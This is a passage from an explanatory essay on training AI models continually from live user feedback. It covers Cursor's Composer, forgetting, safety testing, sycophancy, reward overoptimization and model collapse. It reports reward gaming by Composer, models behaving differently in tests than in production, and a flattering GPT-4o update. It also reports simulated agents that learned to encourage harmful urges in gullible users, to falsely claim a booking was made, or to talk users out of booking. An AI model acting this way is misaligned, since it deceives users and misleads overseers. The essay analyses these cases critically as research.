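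Live training is only part of how Cursor builds these models. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company built Composer 2.5 by starting from the openly available weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, training them further on a large body of code, and then using reinforcement learning in a simulated coding environment. Jackson and colleagues use live data because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

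### Gaps in the reward

Composer learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but it never scored worse than editing, so the rate of edits fell sharply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

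Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this sort of cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This is a good argument when the complaints reach the training data. Users were presumably annoyed by the broken commands, but the software had thrown away the examples that would have recorded their annoyance.

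### Why old data misleads training

Reinforcement learning calculates weight updates from the outputs of the model it is training. After an update, the stored records are from a slightly different model. Suppose Tab suggests too many code comments and programmers reject most of them. One update makes comments rarer, as the programmers wanted. If Cursor keeps training on the same records, the old rejections will keep making comments rarer, until the model leaves out useful ones too.

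A developer can correct for this by giving old records different weights, but the correction becomes less reliable as the old and new models diverge. Cursor addresses this by releasing each version quickly and collecting fresh responses to it. In 2025, each round took one and a half to two hours for Tab. Jackson and colleagues add that even fresh data are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

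The rapid cycle therefore makes training more accurate as well as faster. It is practical because most of Composer's users respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since people will be judging finished work. In other fields, feedback could take much longer. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real-world trials, and suggest that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. More copies of a research agent could run more trials at once, but they couldn't shorten each trial.

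### Forgetting, and how to test for it

Updating a model can also damage skills that have nothing to do with the new data. The same weights help with many tasks, so training a model only on customer service can make it worse at mathematics, and the data has no mathematics examples to correct the decline. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Users might not notice for some time, because those who supply the data don't ask about mathematics.

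In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting as the drop in a model's average score on six general tests after it was trained on a new skill. The tests covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and coding. In a harder version, they taught one model three skills in sequence (chemistry questions, choosing the right software tool, and medical reasoning) and tested all three throughout training. With ordinary training on expert examples, performance on each skill dropped once the model started learning the next.

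Their own method caused much less forgetting. As in Meituan's training, the teacher is a copy of the model with extra information, here an expert's answer to the question. The student writes a response from the question alone, and at each token the training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. On the software-tool task, the model solved 42 percent of problems without expert examples and all of them with examples, so the teacher was much more accurate than the student. Because the student trains on its own responses rather than the expert's wording, its existing behaviour changes less. One model learned all three skills in turn this way and largely kept the earlier ones.

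Shenfeld and colleagues also taught a model facts about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly. The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, required knowing about the disasters but did not name them.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
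| No update, but the correct article supplied each time | 91 | 100 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |

The model that was given the article did best, so a developer may not need to change the weights just to add facts. But in ordinary use a memory system has to find the correct article, and in the tests described earlier these systems mostly failed when a stored fact was relevant only by implication. The 98 percent score on indirect questions suggests that training facts into the weights could help with that problem.

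The method needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary training and takes four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary training with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion, which is encouraging for larger models. Some forgetting remained, and three skills in sequence is a short test for a model that might receive thousands of updates. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert examples and left learning from user conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines failures of self-distillation in models that reason at length before answering.

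### A model that writes its own lessons

In these experiments, people chose what the model should learn from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) instead used a system called SEAL to train a small model to write its own "self-edits", which consist of training data and settings for an update to the model's weights.

For each practice task, the model wrote 15 self-edits, and the system applied each one to a separate copy of the model. It then tested the 15 updated copies and reinforced the self-edits that led to a correct answer. On new tasks, 72.5 percent of the model's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20 percent before this training. Without any update, the model solved none of the tasks.

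This is one of the more direct demonstrations that a model can get better at improving itself, and the improvement carried over to tasks outside its practice set. But the practice tasks had known answers, and users' requests usually don't. The self-edits also performed worse than update settings researchers had chosen in advance. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but SEAL lets the model choose only the data and settings for a fixed update procedure. The model could therefore get better at using that procedure but not replace it.

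### Learning several users' preferences

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates a personal agent's weights from conversation. After each reply, a judge model reads the user's next message and scores the reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message includes a usable correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. The system then calculates how the hint would have changed the agent's probabilities and trains the agent in that direction. Training runs separately from the conversations, so users don't have to wait.

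The team tested the system with three simulated users who shared a 4-billion-parameter model. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent satisfied a user's preference in its first reply three times in a row, without a reminder.

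| Method | One user at a time | Three users together |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the weights (OpenClaw-RL) | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Saved memory (Mem0) | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Saved memory (Cognee) | 15.1 | 14.9 |

With one user, changing the weights was no faster than saving notes, but with three it was about a third faster, so each user benefited from what the model had learned with the others. This is the closest thing here to a test of pooled experience, and the result supported Patel. But it used only three simulated users and simple matters of style, and it didn't measure whether the agent became more capable.

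The three preferences also didn't conflict, because the model could tell from the task whether it was doing homework, grading it or commenting on it. Suppose instead that the programmer and another customer both ask for a function that reads dates, but the programmer's office writes the day first and the other customer's office writes the month first. If their requests give no clue about the office, no single set of weights can satisfy both, and each customer's corrections make the model worse for the other. The developer could keep such preferences in saved notes and use the weights only for skills that everyone needs, or give each customer separate weights.

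Keeping separate weights for each user takes a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so full copies for a million users would need 140 million gigabytes. Developers can greatly reduce this by storing a small set of adjustments for each user on top of a shared model, but a server still works most efficiently when it runs many people's requests through identical weights.

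Privacy is another reason to keep customers' data separate. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a detail from one company's code could turn up in another's. A developer can easily delete a saved note if a customer asks. But to be certain of removing the same information from the model's weights, the developer would have to go back to a version from before that training and redo every later update without it. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could ease both problems. But the more a developer separates its customers' data, the less experience it can pool, and the argument for acceleration depends on pooling.

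### Would pooled experience compound?

Patel himself doubts that each additional copy would add as much as the last. He suggests that the first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next thousand would learn less. The millionth may see little that the others haven't. He wouldn't be surprised if the benefit followed a power law in the number of copies, meaning that each doubling multiplied capability by the same factor.

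If a model's capability grew with the number of copies raised to the power of 0.1, an invented exponent, doubling its capability would take about a thousand times as many copies. The loop would compound only if each doubling of capability led to more than a thousandfold increase in copies. A larger exponent would lower this threshold, but nobody has measured the exponent for a deployed model.

Some experience is also hard to share. Patel describes a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides, so an agent that learned the job there would have to relearn some of it elsewhere. Patel thinks people underrate how much of most jobs consists of knowledge like this. If he is right, copies of the agent in ten thousand laboratories would learn a lot that is useful, but much of what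 each copy learned would help only its own laboratory.

A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that some jobs have a much longer tail of unusual situations than consulting. In AI research, the reader expected even the billionth copy to see something important that the others had missed. The objection is serious because better AI research could speed up the next round of improvement. But Cursor's method would probably waste most such discoveries. It averages over large batches because individual responses are noisy, so an insight from one copy in a billion would barely change the model's weights. To make use of it, a system would have to recognise the insight, check it and count it more heavily than the other records, and good research is hard to recognise.

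Pooled experience could still compound if it made the model learn faster as well as know more. A developer could test this by counting how many sessions the model needs to learn a new customer's job after it has worked for ten customers, then a hundred, then a thousand. The OpenClaw-RL result suggests that the number might fall at first. If it then levelled off, the model would keep adding skills without learning any faster. That could still transform the economy if the skills covered most jobs, as they would in Patel's "one AI" that knows every job.

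He also doesn't expect the company that first makes progress on continual learning to get far ahead of the others. He thinks its early version would be limited, and that rivals would soon work out how to copy it.

### Safety tests on a model that keeps changing

Frequent updates make it harder to know whether an old safety test still applies. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. A model updated every five hours would go through about 370 versions in that time. Developers can run automated tests much faster, but carefully trying to draw out dangerous behaviour often needs people.

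Small changes can also add up even if every update passes its tests. If each update made a model 0.1 percent less reliable at refusing dangerous requests, a quick test would not detect the change, but at one update every five hours, the model would be about 13 percent less reliable after a month. A developer that compared each version only with the one before could miss the decline. Comparing every version with a fixed reference would reveal it, if the tests covered refusals. Composer's falling edit rate was easy to spot because editing is the product's main purpose, but a coding company might not routinely measure how readily its model writes malware.

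Corrêa and colleagues warn that user selection could work against safety training. That risk also applies here, because a system that treats users' unhappy replies as signs of failure will refuse less often. The developer can add examples of proper refusals to each batch, but has to keep checking that they are enough to offset the pressure from users.

Testing the current version doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in production. If it can also tell when it is in a safety test, its behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

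Silver and Sutton see some safety advantages in continual learning. An agent could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it, and developers could correct a badly chosen reward gradually instead of leaving a fixed system to pursue it. Cursor's repairs to Composer's reward are a modest example of such correction. A fast release process also lets a developer fix a dangerous fault within hours of finding it, or go back to an earlier version.

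A developer could keep some of these benefits by running quick tests on every update and thorough ones on a schedule, with a safety margin to allow for changes between the thorough tests. If a model's score on a test of cyberattack skills had never risen by more than one point a week, and was still ten points below the level that called for stronger safeguards, weekly testing would probably give enough warning. The margin would be much less reassuring if the updates had begun to compound, because the score would then rise faster than it had in the past.

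## What user approval teaches a model, and where it misleads

However often a developer updates a model, it can only learn what the feedback contains. Developers want correct and useful work, but users' clicks, ratings, replies and continued use depend on more than the quality of the work. Suppose the programmer asks whether her invoice function is ready to release. The model could reply that the function looks great, or point out that it mishandles refunds in foreign currencies. The second answer is more useful to her, but she may well give the first a thumbs-up, because she won't discover the fault until a customer complains weeks later. Training on her rating would then move the next model slightly towards the worse answer.

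One mistaken rating has little effect on what a model learns, but if many users make the same mistake, their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

### Who gives ratings, and for what

Very few people rate chatbot replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can add to replies from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. About one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. A heart might mean that the reply was excellent or only that the conversation was pleasant. A missing heart means even less, since nearly all good replies lack one, but replies without one had to serve as negative examples in the training data.

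The team chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would come back. If the share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on a user's first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. Retention matters to a company, but people can return to a chatbot for flattery as well as for accurate answers.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In a live test, giving hearts a small weight in training produced 9.7 percent more of them than giving them no weight, and a larger weight produced 28 percent more. The replies became more positive and bubbly, while scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Training that weighted hearts too heavily also taught the model to end its replies with lines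 such as "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because it had learned the link between hearts and goodbyes.

Some users rate answers to change the model. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of conversations and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They also read examples in which users praised a model for not refusing an improper request, sometimes to encourage it to go further. This supports the concern of Corrêa and colleagues that user selection could work against safety training. Low participation makes the problem worse. If ordinary users react to one message in a thousand, someone who reacts to every message has as much influence as a thousand of them.

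Sincere approval can also mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appears can't reflect that regret. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may want to defer to an AI, in which case their approval would be less of a mistake.

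### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, for which it gave user ratings a larger part in training. The new version, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

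In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

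This is weaker evidence against ratings than people sometimes suggest. OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report the new signal's effect on its own. It also said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much the same approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the trial.

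OpenAI then promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy, take expert testers' impressions more seriously and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when its metrics were good. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. In a comment collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he said he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

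User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the fault within days of the release, which supports the view that live use can correct a bad reward. But the fault was easy to see because the model flattered everybody. A model that misled only a few people would have been much harder to catch.

### Learning which users to mislead

Researchers had already produced such a model in simulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that began with Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, simulated users, played by another language model, talked to the current model and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on those ratings before the next round.

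In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged it. In another, they asked an agent to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the agent mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the therapist learned to encourage the urges and the booking agent learned to claim it had booked the ticket.

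Having mostly sensible users doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning to harm the others. To test this, the team made only 2 percent of the therapist's users susceptible and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98 percent approved of good advice. The trained model gave good advice to the 98 percent and encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2 percent. It could treat the two groups differently and win approval from both, as long as something in the conversation distinguished them. Training on paid raters' judgments is less exposed to this problem, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

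Williams and colleagues tried two main defences. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. The therapist's harmful behaviour hardly changed, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, but they did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests could have concluded that the defence had worked.

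The second defence used GPT-4o-mini to find harmful conversations and remove them before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the agent from lying, but it then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter model to recognise as a problem, and probably would have been for a real user too.

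These experiments used small models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The simulated users followed instructions to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how many real people would do the same. But the conclusion requires only a small minority, and the ratings of Claude conversations make it plausible that such a minority exists.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

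The simulated users in those experiments rewarded the wrong behaviour from the start. Even a fairly accurate reward can mislead if a developer optimises against it too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. They then used a proxy to select answers and checked whether the large model's scores had improved too.

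The simplest way to optimise for a proxy's score is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n optimises for the score more strongly.

The proxy can go wrong through random error or by learning a pattern that may not hold beyond its training data. If random errors vary as much as true quality does, half of the winning answer's apparent advantage comes from lucky errors. In a simple model, a higher score still means higher quality on average, so further optimisation is wasteful but harmless. Learning a misleading pattern is more damaging. For example, longer answers may have been better among those that people compared, so the proxy learns to favour length. With enough optimisation, the winning answers become longer than any in the training data, and the extra length may make them worse.

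To turn this into a formula, we need a measure of how far optimisation has moved the model. Gao and colleagues use d, the square root of the divergence between the model's original answers and its optimised ones. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Suppose that true quality at first rises by α for each unit of d, and that this rate falls steadily as the answers move away from those that people compared. If the rate at distance d is α − 2βd, adding up the gains gives:

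quality gain = αd − βd² = d(α − βd)

The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β), where the rate reaches zero, and more optimisation beyond that point lowers quality. Gao and colleagues found this formula by fitting curves to their results, so the steadily falling rate is only one possible explanation for it. But they chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

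The table works through a case with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These two values are invented.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Choosing from ten answers brings most of the benefit. The gain peaks at 147 answers, and by 60,000 a third of it is gone. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), but it also rises and then falls. Meta saw the same mismatch with real users when version 12 of its character model won far more of the reward model's comparisons but people engaged with it less deeply.

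*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same problem in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Fresh feedback should help, because people then judge the kinds of answers the model currently gives. In the reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with new feedback for each, adds βd log k to the final quality. This supports Cursor's practice of collecting new responses after each update, but each extra round adds less than the one before. Going from eight rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes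 that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

More feedback also helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much improvement a given number of comparisons allows. With M pairwise comparisons, people judge at most 2M different answers, and the developer can do no better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. That limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much feedback raises it by only 38 percent.

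Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. True quality grew about as slowly as predicted. At that scale, 1 percent more comparisons raises the theoretical limit by roughly 0.04 percent, a fifth of the figure assumed in the earlier example of a user-driven loop. A loop that depended on collecting more ratings of the same kind would be unlikely to compound. But the calculation covers only comparisons chosen in advance. A developer can also retrain the model, collect ratings of its better answers and repeat the process, a case the paper leaves to future work.

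Quality also grew slowly when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as data accumulate, but errors caused by a widespread liking for flattery don't, because new ratings repeat them. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want. The curve in the table is therefore probably too optimistic for a company training on user approval.

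### Do users' own words help?

Written complaints carry more information than ratings, and Liu and colleagues tested whether this makes them more useful for training. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either with the complaint or from the original request alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on the new answers and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of short questions written by people, and WildBench, a harder set of real requests. These are the results with conversations from WildChat:

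| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, written without seeing them | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, written using them | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training with user complaints gave Mistral and Vicuna their best scores on the short questions. On the harder requests, both models scored lower than when they were trained on new answers written without the complaints, and Vicuna scored lower than it did without the extra training. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, which didn't require feedback.

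Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions. Complaints may also reflect personal preferences, like the programmer's complaint about her date format. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) filtered such feedback out of their data. A model judged that only 47.9 percent of the real feedback they collected should apply to everyone asking the same question.

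They also argue that researchers have undervalued feedback because of how they measure it. They took good answers, inserted errors such as a reversed condition in a program, and asked two models to improve the answers. The smaller model fixed 42.7 percent of the errors without feedback and 77.9 percent with it, while feedback raised the larger model's rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent. But when a strong AI judge compared the larger model's two versions of each answer, it chose the one written without feedback more often.

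The judge seems to have missed the errors. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 54.6 percent of the time for the larger model and 80.9 percent for the smaller one. In real conversations, the figures were 34 and 54 percent. Errors that a model can't find without help are probably also harder for an AI judge to spot, and those are the cases where a user's message can add the most.

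This weakens the negative result, since Liu and colleagues also used an AI judge, but doesn't overturn it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves a particular answer, not whether training on improved answers makes a better model. Their results on real conversations are also less certain than those on inserted errors, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic test of whether an answer had addressed the feedback. The two studies are compatible if complaints help fix the answers they refer to but developers have to decide which ones would also improve answers for other users.

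### Outcomes as a substitute for approval

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by training the model on outcomes instead of approval. Outcomes include passed tests and edits that stay in the program, and a model can't make a failing test pass by flattering the programmer. In the simulated booking task, checking the ticket seller's records would have exposed the agent's lie immediately.

But checking only for a ticket would not have taught that agent to be honest. The tool had failed, so an honest agent and a lying one would both have scored zero on that check. If users' approval still counted at all, the lie would have scored higher. The developer would also have to penalise false reports, which is easy here because the software already has a record of the error.

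How much outcomes can replace approval depends on the kind of work:

| Work | Outcome a developer could record | What the outcome can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Tests pass; the edit is still there weeks later | Faults that the tests don't cover and nobody has noticed |
| Formal proofs and well-defined planning problems | A checker accepts the answer | Whether the problem was worth solving |
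| Bookings, refunds and account changes | The company's database shows the change | Whether it was what the customer needed |
| Tax returns, medical treatment, business strategy | An audit, a recovery or a profit, often much later | How much the AI's advice contributed |
| Personal advice, companionship, creative writing | Usually nothing that software can check | Most of what matters |

In work of the third kind, useful learning may not need ratings. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (Zhang, 2025) describes a set of task bots, including one for restaurants, that were refined on only 30 real conversations per task. Users had not rated these conversations, so a reward model estimated the quality of each reply. The refined bots did better on an automatic measure that included whether they had completed the task.

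Outcome signals have gaps too, as Cursor found when its model learned to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of editing. These gaps are usually easier to fix than a bias in approval, because a developer can add a missing test or penalty, whereas it's hard to correct users' ratings of advice they aren't qualified to judge.

Approval can do the most harm in the cases covered by the last row of the table. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in personal conversations, and Sharma and colleagues found the potential for harm concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. A developer that trains on approval will therefore get many of its ratings from conversations where it has little else to check those ratings against.

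Software is the most promising case for a user-driven loop, because its outcomes are relatively easy to check and better programming also helps with AI research. Developers can already train models on programming exercises without users, but users add tasks that somebody needed done and evidence of whether the result was still in use weeks later.

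## Whether a model can learn beyond what it and its users already know

A passed test or a surviving edit is useful for training partly because it comes from outside the model. If a developer instead asked a model for a million programs and trained the next model on all of them, without filtering, the training data would contain only what the old model could already do, plus chance. For a loop to keep adding to what a model knows, new information has to enter on each round, and users are one possible source of it.

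### Where new information enters

Information theory makes this idea precise. One thing carries information about another if knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Let W be a fact about the world, such as the date order in the programmer's office, and write I(W; X) for the information that X carries about W. If the new model learns only from data that the old model generated, the data-processing inequality guarantees that:

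I(W; new model) ≤ I(W; data) ≤ I(W; old model)

So if the old model has no idea which date order the office uses, a million of its programs won't reveal it.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a training loop "information-closed" when everything in it comes from the current model and chance. Fresh human data, feedback from the environment, or a checker that doesn't depend on the current model would open the loop, but a judge that changes along with the model would not. In one such loop, the judge's critiques looked plausible at every round while the quality of the work collapsed.

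The inequality limits what a model can know about the world, but a model can still get better at using the information it has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that more computation can extract more from the same evidence. For example, the rules and starting numbers of a sudoku determine its solution, but finding it takes computation, and a model that trains on solutions it has found may solve the next puzzle faster. This helps explain how the planning models could improve a little even when they trained on unchecked plans. A closed loop could therefore make a model better at mathematics, but the model couldn't learn from it how a new drug affects patients.

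Users can give a model information it lacks even when they write nothing. If the programmer keeps one version of her invoice function and deletes another, her choice may depend on which one gave the right totals for real invoices that the model had no access to.

### How much a rating can carry

Ratings carry very little information, especially when most of them are positive. If a fraction p of ratings are positive, the average rating carries at most:

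H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

When 90 percent of ratings are positive, a thumbs-up carries only 0.152 bits of information because the developer expected it, while a thumbs-down carries 3.322 bits because it is rarer. The average is (0.9 × 0.152) + (0.1 × 3.322), or about 0.47 bits per rating.

Most of the information in a user's rating may have nothing to do with the quality of the answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and users give a thumbs-up to 95 percent of the right ones and 85 percent of the wrong ones. Then 90 percent of ratings are positive, but each rating carries only about 0.02 bits of information about whether the answer was right. The developer would need roughly fifty ratings to learn as much as from one reliable yes or no.

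A written correction can carry far more information than the rating. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the information in a text by how badly a language model predicts it. If the model gives each token of a 20-token correction a probability of about one in eight, each token carries about 3 bits and the whole correction about 60, over a hundred times the maximum for the rating.

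Some of those bits reflect only the user's choice of words, and a typing error adds bits without adding useful information. But if the programmer explains that refunds should use the exchange rate from the original invoice, and the model had given equal probability to a thousand possible rules including this one, her message supplies about 10 useful bits. That is still about twenty times the most that an average rating could carry.

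### Model collapse

Training on a model's own output can also lose information. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (July 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described this loss, which they called model collapse. When each model is trained on its predecessor's output, rare material disappears first, and after many generations the output may barely resemble the original data.

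*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the cause with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times and then makes a new die whose probabilities match the results, there is a 16 percent chance that no 2 came up. In that case, the new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die made from its rolls. If the process continues, other numbers disappear until only one number is left. Rare things tend to disappear first. Something that appears in one of every thousand documents has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of a thousand.

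Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for the whole training set, and trained the next generation on that. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on real text scored 34. Later generations that saw none of the real text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the real text, the decline was minor.

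The larger decline depended on throwing the original data away, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the data at each round and adding new data to the old. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The models got steadily worse when new stories replaced the originals, and did as well or better when the stories accumulated.

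Gerstgrasser and colleagues also explained the difference mathematically for a simple linear model. If the first fit has an expected squared error of e, replacing the data adds another e at every round, so after n rounds the error is ne. If the data accumulate, the batch added at round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its mistakes shift the fit by 1/i as much, and the squared error by 1/i² as much. The total error is then at most:

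e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64e

The error stays below this limit however many rounds the developer runs. But in the same study, image models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a growing pool of synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on the real data.

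Since then, researchers have mostly shifted from asking whether collapse is inevitable to asking which conditions cause it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers will delete their old data, but they consider the loss of rare material a real threat. Schaeffer had also helped lead the accumulation study, so the paper is partly a defence of his own work.

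More recent papers agree that model collapse can be avoided. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) concludes that collapse depends on contamination from unstable sources, and that a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid it if the data comes from a stable source. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews several results in which fresh real data or accumulated older data stabilised training.

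Model collapse is therefore a weak reason to expect user-driven loops to fail. Each round brings new messages from people, and the developer can keep the old ones. But keeping the error bounded doesn't mean the model improves. The main remaining danger is that the model loses uncommon knowledge, such as how to use an obscure programming language that few users ask about.

### Can a model's traits grow without new information?

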